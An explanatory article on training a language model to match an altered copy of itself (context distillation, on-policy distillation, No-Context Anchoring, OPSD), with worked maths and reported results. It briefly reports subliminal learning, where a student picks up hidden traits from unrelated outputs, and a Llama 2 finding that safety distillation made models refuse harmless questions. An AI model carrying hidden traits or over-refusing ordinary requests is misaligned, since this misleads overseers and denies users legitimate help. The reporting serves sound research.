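# Training a language model toward an altered copy of itself

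## How a model can learn from an altered copy of itself

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is often a larger or stronger model, but it can also be an altered copy of the student, called an *altered self-teacher*. A developer copies a language model, changes how the copy computes its predictions (for example, by giving it extra instructions or adding numbers to its internal state), and trains the original to match the copy's predictions. The developer then discards the copy. The original now behaves more or less as the altered copy did, but without the extra instructions or numbers.

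Developers use the method to build a long prompt into a model, improve its reasoning, change when it refuses requests, mark its text with a statistical signature, and remove chosen knowledge. Each use aims at one change, but the student imitates the copy's predictions as a whole, so it can also pick up changes the developer did not intend. All of these uses therefore raise the question of when this happens and to what extent.

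### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

Given the words "The soup was too", a transformer, the usual design for language models, first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a *residual stream*, a vector at each token's position that every layer reads and adds its result to. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

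Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), an attention head compares the vector at the current position with itself and with the vector at each earlier position, giving each position a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then adds to the current position a mixture of information from all these positions in proportion to their weights. At "too", a head might put most of its weight on "soup". The feed-forward block works on each position separately and also adds its result to the stream.

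After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting 2 from one token's logit divides its odds against any other token by e², or about 7.4.

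### Changing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers in its learned matrices. Fine-tuning starts with a trained model and repeatedly adjusts its weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from their targets. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of compute and memory for a large model.

Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, takes fewer computing resources than training every weight. It freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns an addition to it, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r can be very small. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues set r to 4, adapted only two kinds of attention matrix, and shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can add BA into W₀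 after training, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before.

In LoRA, B starts at zero, so at the first training step the student computes the same outputs as the original model and differs from the altered copy only because of the alteration. The same is true of full fine-tuning that starts from the original weights. But the two methods probably don't produce equivalent models by the end of training. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that they leave weight matrices with very different structure, so a side effect of one method may not appear with the other.

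### The common procedure

All the uses listed above follow the same steps:

1. Copy the model and freeze the copy's weights.
2. Alter the copy's prompt, activations, attention or logits.
3. Choose texts, or have the student or the copy write them.
4. Run the altered copy over each text and compute its next-token probabilities at every position.
5. Run the student over the same text without the alteration, and adjust its weights so that its probabilities move towards the copy's.
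6. Discard the copy and the alteration, and use the student alone.

In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) add a fixed vector to the residual stream of a frozen copy of the model wherever the copy predicts a response token. The student model writes the responses, learns from the copy's probabilities at each token, and runs without the vector after training.

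Step 5 must move the student toward the copy while keeping the copy fixed. The general loss in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) applies a "stop-gradient" operation to the teacher's probabilities, so training treats them as constants. This matters when the two models share weights, because training could otherwise also reduce the difference between them by making the copy respond less to its alteration.

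### Four places to alter the copy

Different kinds of alteration enter at different points in a model's pass over "The soup was too". A prompt enters at the start. For example, a developer can put an instruction to complain about seasoning before the sentence, and every layer then processes the longer input. *Context distillation* means training a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. *Privileged context* is information, such as a worked solution, that the teacher has but the student never receives.

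The developer alters activations, the vectors inside the network, by adding a *steering vector* to the residual stream at a chosen layer. The layers above it then process the shifted state. The developer can alter attention by changing the scores or weights inside the heads, for instance by evening them out until "soup" counts for no more than "the". The model still receives every word but can no longer draw selectively on the ones that matter. The developer alters logits after the final layer, by adding or subtracting numbers for chosen tokens just before the softmax.

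An alteration's effect is harder to predict when more computation follows it. A developer can work out the effect of a change to the logits with simple arithmetic. A steering vector still passes through the remaining layers, and Lu and colleagues point out that the same vector changes the predictions differently in different contexts. A prompt passes through the entire network.

### A worked example with three tokens

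Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "hot", "salty" and "thin", and the developer subtracts 2 from the copy's logit for "hot".

| Next token | Original model | Altered copy | Gradient on the student's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.70 | 0.24 | +0.46 |
| salty | 0.20 | 0.51 | −0.31 |
| thin | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

The subtraction multiplies 0.70 by e⁻², which gives about 0.095. Dividing all three numbers by their new total, 0.395, makes them sum to one again. "Salty" stays twice as probable as "thin" because the developer did not change either logit.

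The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, it comes in two directions:

- forward KL = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), about 0.45 here
- reverse KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), about 0.47 here

KL is measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL averages over the student's. Many programs instead minimise the cross-entropy −Σᵢ qᵢ ln pᵢ, which, as Song and Zheng note, equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy. The student cannot affect the teacher's entropy. In the example, the cross-entropy starts at 1.48 and cannot fall below the teacher's entropy of 1.03.

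The last column of the table shows how fast forward KL rises as each student logit rises. Each value is the student's probability minus the teacher's, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) derived in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Training moves against the gradient, so the logit for "hot" goes down and the other two go up. If training could change the logits directly, one step of size 1 would bring the student to 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14 and cut forward KL from 0.45 to 0.18. But training has to change the weights, which also produce the predictions for every other text.

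Reverse KL gives a similar first step here, of +0.42, −0.28 and −0.14. Both measures reach zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a student that could match the copy exactly would end up with the same distribution under either one. The direction matters when the student can't match the copy exactly, which may well be the case when it lacks the copy's prompt. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two separate humps and a student that can form only one. Forward KL spreads the student's probability across both humps and the empty stretch between them, while reverse KL concentrates it on one hump. For language models, Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL's tendency to concentrate probability makes the student's text less varied, and that the training signal becomes unstable where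 the teacher is uncertain.

The example also shows why developers prefer full distributions to sampled tokens. If the developer trained on a single token drawn from the copy, it would be "salty" or "thin" about three times in four, and the training step would lower the probability of "hot". Otherwise the token would be "hot", and the step would raise the probability that the alteration was meant to lower. Over many draws the average gradient is the same as in the table, but a full distribution gives that average in a single step. It also ranks the alternatives. Hinton and colleagues observed that a classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. Such ratios reveal how the classifier generalises, which a single correct label does not.

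The developer also chooses whether to keep the copy's weights frozen or update them to follow the student's during training. Song and Zheng describe both schedules. With a frozen copy, the target for "hot" stays at 0.24. Updating the copy can make a moderate change drastic. If the developer replaces the copy with the trained student and subtracts 2 again, the target drops to about 0.04.

### Who writes the training text

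The probabilities at each position depend on the words before it. In *off-policy* training, those words come from a source other than the student, usually the teacher. In *on-policy* training, the student generates them, and the teacher scores each position in the student's text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, who makes excellent moves in positions a novice rarely reaches, and on-policy training to having each of your own moves graded.

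Off-policy text is a problem because the student, once in use, continues from its own words and mistakes. Song and Zheng cite older work on imitation showing that if a learner errs at a small rate ε in the expert's situations, its extra loss over T steps can in the worst case grow as εT². Consulting the expert in the learner's own situations improves on this, if the expert can recover from the learner's errors. But the survey reports that in mathematical reasoning, a fixed teacher completes fewer solutions correctly as the student-written text it must continue gets longer.

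The source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence are independent choices, though papers tend to pair them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) contrasts off-policy training under forward KL with on-policy training under reverse KL, and *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) uses reverse KL on student-written text as its main objective. However, *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) uses forward KL in both its off-policy and on-policy losses, which differ only in which model produces the text. Lu and colleagues also combine student-written text with forward KL.

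A reader would notice the alteration in text written by the altered copy, because the soups would be salty. But text written by the student looks like the original model's, at least early in training, and the alteration reaches the student only through the probabilities the altered copy assigns to that text.

### Why train the change in at all

The altered copy already behaves as the developer wants, and the simplest reason not to use it directly is the extra computation and setup it requires. A prompt takes up room in the input, and the model must process it for every request. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* points out that training the prompt into the weights removes this overhead. A steering vector or a change to attention takes less computation to run, but it needs a hook, a piece of code that interrupts the model's computation and edits it, and everyone who serves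 the model has to install that hook correctly. If a method needs a second pass through the model to compute its alteration, training can remove that pass too.

A change trained into the weights is also copied with them. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can delete a prompt or leave out a hook in a minute. Removing a change from the weights takes more effort, though how much more has to be tested.

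The drawback of training the change into the weights is that it can no longer simply be switched off. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) list reversibility as an advantage of prompts and steering over fine-tuning, which is hard to undo. They also warn that full fine-tuning is prone to forgetting and unintended drift in behaviour. LoRA is easier to undo if the developer has kept B and A and can subtract BA, but a user who has received only the merged weights can't do this.

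### Origins of the method

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. In 2006 Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and a colleague compressed an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, into a single network. Hinton and colleagues generalised the idea in 2015 and named it distillation. In one of their experiments, a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits and a smaller one made 146. When they trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities as well as the correct labels, it made 74 errors.

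Self-distillation, in which the teacher is no larger than the student, came soon after. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained students with the same design as their teachers and found, to their surprise, that the students did better. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, confirmed the improvement for well-trained image classifiers. The gain was small (accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7% on one test with 100 image categories), and further rounds did not reliably add to it. They also reported evidence against one leading explanation, that the student learns image features that the teacher missed.

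Furlanello and colleagues started each student from random weights and left the teacher unaltered, so the student had everything to learn. In this field, the student starts as an exact copy of the unaltered teacher. It learns only from the alteration, because without it the KL divergence between the two would be zero from the start.

### Two ways to learn too much

A student can still learn more than the developer intended, and one reason is that the alteration itself changes too much. Suppose the developer only wanted the model to describe soup as "hot" less often. Subtracting 2 from the logit for "hot" also made "salty" the most probable word. If the copy applies the subtraction everywhere, it also makes "hot" less likely after "Careful, the stove is still", where the reader needs that word. A student that matches the copy perfectly learns these side effects too. Developers can catch such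 faults before any training by comparing the altered copy with the original on ordinary tasks.

The other reason is that a model can learn things through imitation that are not visible in the training text. Hinton and colleagues reported a harmless example in 2015. They trained a small network (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher) on pictures of digits, with every 3 removed. The student at first got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong. After they raised one parameter, the student's built-in bias towards answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of them. (They chose the size of the increase using the test set, which slightly inflates this figure.) The student must have learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. Language models can pass on unwanted traits in a similar way. In *subliminal learning*, a student acquires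 a trait of its teacher from outputs that have no apparent connection to the trait. Inspecting the training text will not reveal this, so developers have to test the trained student on subjects that its training did not cover.

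## Training a prompt's effect into the weights

The simplest way to alter a copy of a model is to give it a prompt. The developer can write the alteration in plain English and check whether the prompt works by reading the copy's answers before any training. Researchers have trained models toward prompted copies of themselves since 2021, and some of the early trained models learned more than the prompt's author intended.

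### The first experiments

Context distillation came out of an attempt to turn a plain language model into a helpful assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 conversations between a person and a helpful AI. Given this prompt, a model behaved like the assistant in the conversations, but it had to process all 4,600 words every time.

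Askell and colleagues trained the model without the prompt to match the next-token probabilities of the same model with it, using forward KL as the loss. Half of their training text came from ordinary pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and they kept only the 50 highest probabilities at each position. Fine-tuning on the prompt's 14 conversations would have taught the model something different. For example, if a prompt counts upwards from one, a model that reads it continues with the next number, while a model fine-tuned on it learns to write out lists of numbers. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the one trained to match it about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The assistant behaviour came with a slightly lower score on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

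*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) generalized the idea. The developer writes a detailed prompt for the teacher and a shorter one, or none, for the student. The developer can also delete part of the teacher's output, such as its intermediate reasoning, so that the student learns to give the final answer directly.

The recipe worked for several kinds of prompt. In one experiment, the teacher read a description of a language task and four examples, while the student saw only the input. The student's score, which measured overlap with reference answers, rose from 9.0 to 34.7, while the teacher scored 43.4. In another, the teacher's prompt contained four examples of questions translated into database queries. The student went from 0.3% to 22.1% correct, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same four examples reached 13.4%. In a third, a small model could at first add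 eight-digit numbers only by writing out the steps. Training raised its accuracy without those steps from 0% to 95%.

Snell and colleagues also tried to train a student to carry out a task whenever it saw that task's number. Each of the four tasks had its own kind of text, so the student learned to identify the task from the text. It scored 68% with the right number and 61% with another task's number, when it should have failed. They then trained a student on every kind of text with every number. Its score with the wrong number fell to 16%, while its score with the right one was 70%. The instructions in the teacher's prompt were the same both times, so the choice of training text determined what the student learned from them.

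In another experiment, the prompt stated a new, false fact and told the model to leave other facts alone. The student applied the new fact to reworded questions, where its score rose from 34 to 79. But on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, the original model scored 80, the prompted teacher 58 and the student 48. About two thirds of this drop was already present in the teacher, where a developer could have found it before training, and the rest appeared only in the student.

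According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta put a safety prompt in front of adversarial requests, collected its chat models' safer answers, and trained the models to give them without the prompt. Doing the same with ordinary requests made the models less useful and led them to refuse more harmless questions, so Meta limited the method to adversarial requests. Even then, the method sometimes made answers worse, so Meta used a separate model that scores safety to reject those answers.

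### Letting the student write the answers

In these early experiments, the student learned from text it had not written. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (February 2026), Tianzhu Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research instead trained the student on its own answers. The student answers each question without the prompt, a teacher that has the prompt scores every position in the answer, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence between their predictions. Vocabularies often run to tens of thousands of tokens, so to save memory the program computes the divergence at each position over only the student's 256 most probable tokens. This leaves out any token to which the teacher assigns a high probability and the student a very low one, which matters for some prompts.

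The teacher is usually a frozen copy of the student. Ye and colleagues also tried a teacher that shared the student's changing weights, but training became unstable. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, the student trained with the changing teacher won 18.8% of games, and the one trained with the frozen teacher won 53.9%. On medical questions, the two students scored 50.0% and 56.8%, respectively.

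For mathematics and games, a model wrote its own prompts. It attempted 30 problems, drew general lessons from each attempt without knowing the correct answer, and added them to a list. One lesson for mathematics was that remainders often repeat in cycles, which can shorten a calculation. The researchers produced 300 lists and, for the main comparison, chose the one that helped most on a separate set of problems. Drawing lessons was necessary, since lists of lessons raised accuracy on validation problems from 75.1% to 77.4%, while pasting in the raw solutions lowered it to 70.5%.

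The other prompts were short system prompts, which are standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. One instructed the model to give careful, evidence-based answers to multiple-choice medical questions. The other, called the safety prompt in the paper, gave guidelines for deciding whether a text was hateful or offensive.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers or games won. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

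| Model and task | No prompt | Prompt left in | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
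| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The on-policy student did better than the off-policy one in eight of the nine rows, though some margins are small. In Sokoban the difference is three games out of 128, and in Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a small grid without falling into a hole, it is four. The 30.7% for Llama-3.2-3B is odd, since guessing on yes-or-no questions should get about half of them right. The model may often have failed to answer in the required format, in which case part of what it learned from the prompt was the format.

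More surprisingly, both students beat the prompted model in every row, even though they were trained to imitate it. Ye and colleagues point out that the students trained on additional problems that the prompted model was never given. Selection could also have contributed, because the researchers saved each student every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy (for the system prompts, the average of the best three), whereas the prompted model, which was not trained, had only one version.

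*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the system-prompt experiments with the same code and data but averaged the last three saved versions. Its students scored below the prompted original in seven of eight settings. For Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, the student got 77.1% and the prompted original 79.2%. The choice of saved versions doesn't explain the whole difference between the two papers, because Wang and colleagues measured higher scores for the prompted Llama models than the earlier paper did, with the same prompts. The safer conclusion is that an on-policy student recovers most of a system prompt's benefit, and it is uncertain whether the student can outperform the prompted original.

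### Testing for forgetting

Training on mathematics or puzzles could damage unrelated abilities. Ye and colleagues checked for this with IF-Eval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, using a program to verify the results. The on-policy students lost between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points, and the off-policy students between 0.5 and 1.9. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-weight model on the safety prompt, this time with a 7-billion-weight teacher, and tested it on medical questions. The on-policy student kept its original medical accuracy and finished about four points above the off-policy one.

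Wang and colleagues tested the opposite direction and got a less reassuring result. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the medical prompt with the on-policy method, its accuracy on the safety task fell substantially as training went on. They trained for 100 steps, twice as many as Ye and colleagues, which may partly explain the worse result. A student can still follow instructions well after getting worse at another task, and IF-Eval alone would not show this.

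### When the old prompt comes back

A student that has fully absorbed a prompt should do equally well with or without it. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving distilled students their old prompts back in 14 combinations of model and task: eight with system prompts, four with games and two with mathematics. In eight of the 14, the prompt lowered the student's accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. In some of the others, the student still did better with the prompt, which suggests that it had absorbed only part of it. In the rest, the prompt made little difference.

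This could easily happen in practice. A company might distil its system prompt into a model and later put the same instructions back in the prompt, or a customer might write similar ones.

Wang and colleagues measure the problem with a *harm rate*. Among the questions that the student answers correctly without the prompt, it is the share that the student gets wrong with the prompt:

harm rate = P(wrong with prompt | correct without prompt)

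The harm rate counts only losses, so a prompt with a high harm rate can still raise overall accuracy if it fixes more answers than it breaks. Qwen2.5-7B is an example in the table below. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Original with prompt | Student without prompt | Student with prompt | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
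| Qwen3-8B, safety | 79.9 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 |

The Frozen Lake result is the worst of these. Before training, Qwen3-4B won 65.6% of games without the prompt and 75.8% with it. After training, it won 63.8% without the prompt, no better than before, and its win rate with the prompt had dropped by 23 points. In ten of the 14 combinations, the trained model scored lower with the prompt than the original model did with the prompt.

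The harm rates for games and mathematics are probably too high, however. Those tests sampled answers at random from the model's probabilities, so some answers would have changed on a second attempt even with identical input. The clearest example is Qwen3-1.7B, which had a harm rate of 15.9% in mathematics even though its accuracy was practically the same with and without the prompt. The system-prompt tests always took the most probable token, so their harm rates don't have this problem.

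### Why the loss allows it

The cause is that the training loss never involves the student with the prompt. Write p₀ for the student's probabilities without the prompt, p₁ for its probabilities with the prompt, and q₁ for those of the frozen teacher, which always has the prompt. On-policy context distillation minimises

KL(p₀ ‖ q₁)

averaged over the questions. This is the reverse KL divergence, written with the distribution it averages over first. It contains p₀ but not p₁.

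When the teacher is a copy of the student, p₁ and q₁ start out identical because the same weights process the same prompt. Training then changes the student's weights to move p₀, but this also moves p₁, and nothing in the loss keeps p₁ close to q₁. The prompt's effect could plausibly apply twice, once through the weights and once through the input, much as subtracting 2 from a logit twice makes a token far rarer than the developer wanted.

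When Wang and colleagues trained students of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights with the same teacher on the safety task, the larger students had higher harm rates. The larger students also wrote longer answers, and the researchers suspect that small differences between the two behaviours build up over more tokens, but they have not tested this.

### No-Context Anchoring

The obvious repair is to train the student in both situations. If users supply the prompt in a fraction w of cases, the loss becomes

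(1 − w) · KL(p₀ ‖ q₁) + w · KL(p₁ ‖ q₁)

This loss is zero only when p₀ and p₁ both equal q₁, and therefore each other. But training never reaches exactly zero, and two distributions can both be fairly near the teacher while being far from each other. Suppose the teacher gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives A a probability of 0.9 without the prompt and 0.1 with it. Each student distribution is 0.37 nats from the teacher, but the two are 1.76 nats from each other. When Wang and colleagues tried this loss on Llama-3.1-8B with medical questions, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% after ten steps, then gradually recovered.

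Their own method, *No-Context Anchoring*, compares the student's two behaviours directly. They start from the original loss and add a constraint that p₀ and p₁ must stay within some small distance of each other. Since a hard constraint is awkward to enforce during training, they replace it with a penalty of adjustable weight β:

KL(p₀ ‖ q₁) + β · KL(stop[p₀] ‖ p₁)

The first term is the original loss, which moves the student without the prompt towards the teacher. The second term moves the student with the prompt towards the student without it. "Stop" is the stop-gradient operation, so the second term can change p₁ but cannot move p₀ back towards an untrained p₁. β was 0.5 in most of the experiments.

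The penalty averages over p₀, so the program can reuse the training answers that the student has already written without the prompt. The only extra computation is one more pass through the model at each step, to compute p₁ on those answers. Without the stop, the method did hardly better than ordinary distillation, and with the direction of the penalty reversed, accuracy began to decline after about 30 steps.

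A small penalty also limits the harm. The probability of any event can differ between two distributions by at most the square root of half their KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). If the divergence between the student's two distributions over whole answers averages 0.02 nats, putting the prompt back changes the chance of a correct answer by at most 10 percentage points on average.

Anchoring reduced the harm rate in 12 of the 14 combinations. The average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. The share of questions that the student got right both with and without the prompt rose by 5.3 points. A few large improvements account for much of the average reduction in harm, and half of the combinations improved by less than four points or got worse. Llama-3.2-3B's harm rate on medical questions fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. The biggest drop, from 35.7% to 2.4%, was in Sokoban, with a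 1.7-billion-weight student and a 4-billion-weight teacher. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The anchored students usually did slightly better without the prompt too, and Llama-3.1-8B kept more of its accuracy on the safety task after medical training. The added term does not involve the safety task, so keeping the student's two behaviours similar seems to have limited other changes as well, at least in that one test.

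Anchoring is counterproductive when the prompt still helps, because the penalty pulls the student's better behaviour with the prompt towards its worse behaviour without it. In Frozen Lake, the 1.7-billion-weight student with the larger teacher won 73.4% of its games without the prompt and 86.5% with it. With anchoring, it won 74.5% without the prompt and 70.1% with it, and its harm rate rose from 5.6% to 13.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the anchor to how much of the prompt's effect the student has absorbed. A student that learns to give the same answer with and without one system prompt might also become less responsive to other system prompts, and their loss does nothing to prevent this.

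### What a single fixed prompt can transfer

A system prompt is the same for every question, so only the question varies in the teacher's input, and a student can in principle learn the prompt's whole effect. When the teacher instead receives the solution to each problem, the student cannot learn the whole effect, because it cannot infer everything in the solution from the question alone.

However, the student can learn only from the changes that the prompt makes to the teacher. Snell and colleagues added explanations to the teacher's prompt for ten tasks, and the student generally improved most on the tasks where the explanations helped the teacher most (the correlation was 0.75). Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same for safety prompts. They measured the share of harmful requests for which a prompt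 turned the frozen teacher's unsafe answer into a safe one, which ranged from 9% to 78%. In each of three models, the prompts that changed more answers produced safer students. They trained with only three prompts per model, but a developer can make this measurement without training a student and use it to discard weak prompts.

For Qwen3-8B on medical questions, Wang and colleagues used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which barely changed the teacher's accuracy, from 71.2% to 71.4%. After distillation, the student scored 69.3% without the prompt. The drop is about ten questions out of 500 and may be noise, but there was no gain.

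A prompt that helps one model can hurt another. Ye and colleagues gave smaller models mathematical lessons written by an 8-billion-weight model, and the smaller models' accuracy could fall below what it had been with no prompt. The same lessons helped when the larger model read them and the smaller models learned from its probabilities. A self-teacher does not have this option, because it is a copy of the student and can use a prompt only as well as the student could.

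A prompt that should apply only sometimes is also difficult to transfer. Fu and colleagues gave their teacher one prompt that encouraged refusal for harmful requests and another that encouraged helpful answers for harmless ones. The student saw neither prompt and had to learn from the request itself whether to refuse or help. This deals with the excessive refusals that Meta had found, but someone must first label every training request as harmful or harmless.

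The training questions must also cover everything in the prompt that the student should learn. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) distinguishes matching the teacher on a single question, which risks overfitting to that question, from matching the teacher on many different questions about the same text. If a prompt contains a hundred facts, training on questions about ten of them does little to teach the student the rest. Every new prompt needs its own training run, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use. It proposes training a single mapping in advance so that new texts don't need separate runs.

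On-policy training has particular trouble teaching words that the student would never produce by itself. In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) wrote a one-paragraph prompt telling a model that its name was "EdgeRunner AI". The teacher was a copy of the model with this prompt, and the student wrote its answers without the prompt. After training, the student never gave the new name.

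For example, suppose that after "I am", the teacher gives the first token of the name a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it one in a million. Under forward KL, the size of the gradient on that token's logit is the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.9. Under reverse KL, the gradient is p(ln(p / q) − KL), where p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token. If the two models agree about the relative odds of all other tokens, this gradient has a size of about 0.000016, more than 50,000 times smaller. Keeping only the student's 256 most probable tokens would probably remove even that small gradient. Lazaridis and colleagues compared probabilities only for the token that the student had actually written, so the name could not contribute to training until the student happened to write it.

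Lazaridis and colleagues let the student see the prompt while it wrote half of its training answers. They then removed the prompt and trained the student to make those answers more probable. The best saved versions of these students gave the new name in 52% to 67% of answers to direct questions about their identity. The researchers also tried to limit side effects on style and length by training only on tokens that the prompt had made more probable. The highest rate of giving the new name was 58% with this restriction and 67% without it, and accuracy on a mathematics test was similar either way.

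## Teachers that are shown the answer

Instead of using the same system prompt for every question, a developer can give the teacher a different text for each problem, such as its worked solution, while the student receives only the problem. Researchers first used this method in mathematics and soon extended it to models that use tools or process images as well as text. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of work up to August 2026, puts the number of papers at more than two hundred.

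### On-Policy Self-Distillation

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. For each problem, the student writes one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, prompted with the problem, a reference solution, and an instruction to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way. As in other on-policy training, the teacher only scores the student's attempt and writes nothing itself. The loss is forward KL.

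Suppose the problem asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and the student has written "f′(x) = 6x +". The student may split its probability among several next tokens, but the teacher, whose prompt contains "6x + 2", gives "2" a probability close to one. Training then raises the student's probability for "2" at that position.

But most of the disagreement between the two models is about style. In the smallest model that Zhao and colleagues trained, the divergence averaged 0.85 at words such as "maybe", "so" and "wait", and 0.14 at numbers and mathematical terms. To keep style from dominating the loss, they capped how much any single vocabulary token could add to it at each position. Without the cap, that model's accuracy collapsed during training.

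Two related methods give the teacher other information. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, gives the teacher demonstrations of a task, to teach a model new tasks one after another. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), by Jonas Hübotter and colleagues, shows it feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from running the student's code, and a successful attempt at the same problem if the student has produced one. SDPO needs a way to check attempts rather than the written solution that OPSD needs for every problem.

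### The reported gains

The main alternative is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at a problem and makes the correct ones more probable. It gives every token in an attempt the same credit, and it provides no training signal when all the attempts are right or all are wrong. OPSD provides a separate target at every token, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

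Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of 30 competition problems, with 12 answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

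The gain is clear only for the smallest model. The "best" column for OPSD is also generous, because it takes the highest score on each problem set separately. For Qwen3-4B, those scores come from steps 25, 50 and 75, and no single saved version averaged more than 62.8. Zhao and colleagues warn that performance can collapse after 100 steps.

### A second difference between teacher and student

Qwen3 models can either write a long stretch of exploratory reasoning before answering (thinking on) or answer directly (thinking off). In OPSD, the student wrote its training attempts with thinking off, while the teacher scored them with thinking on. The teacher was also shown the answer, so either difference could have produced the gains.

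In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained students with the correct solution in the teacher's prompt, with no solution, and with the solution to a different problem, and they repeated all three with the teacher's thinking turned off. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over four training runs:

| Teacher's mode | Solution in its prompt | Student tested with thinking on | Student tested with thinking off |
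|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| Thinking on | Correct | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| Thinking on | None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Thinking on | Another problem's | 65.1 | 33.2 |
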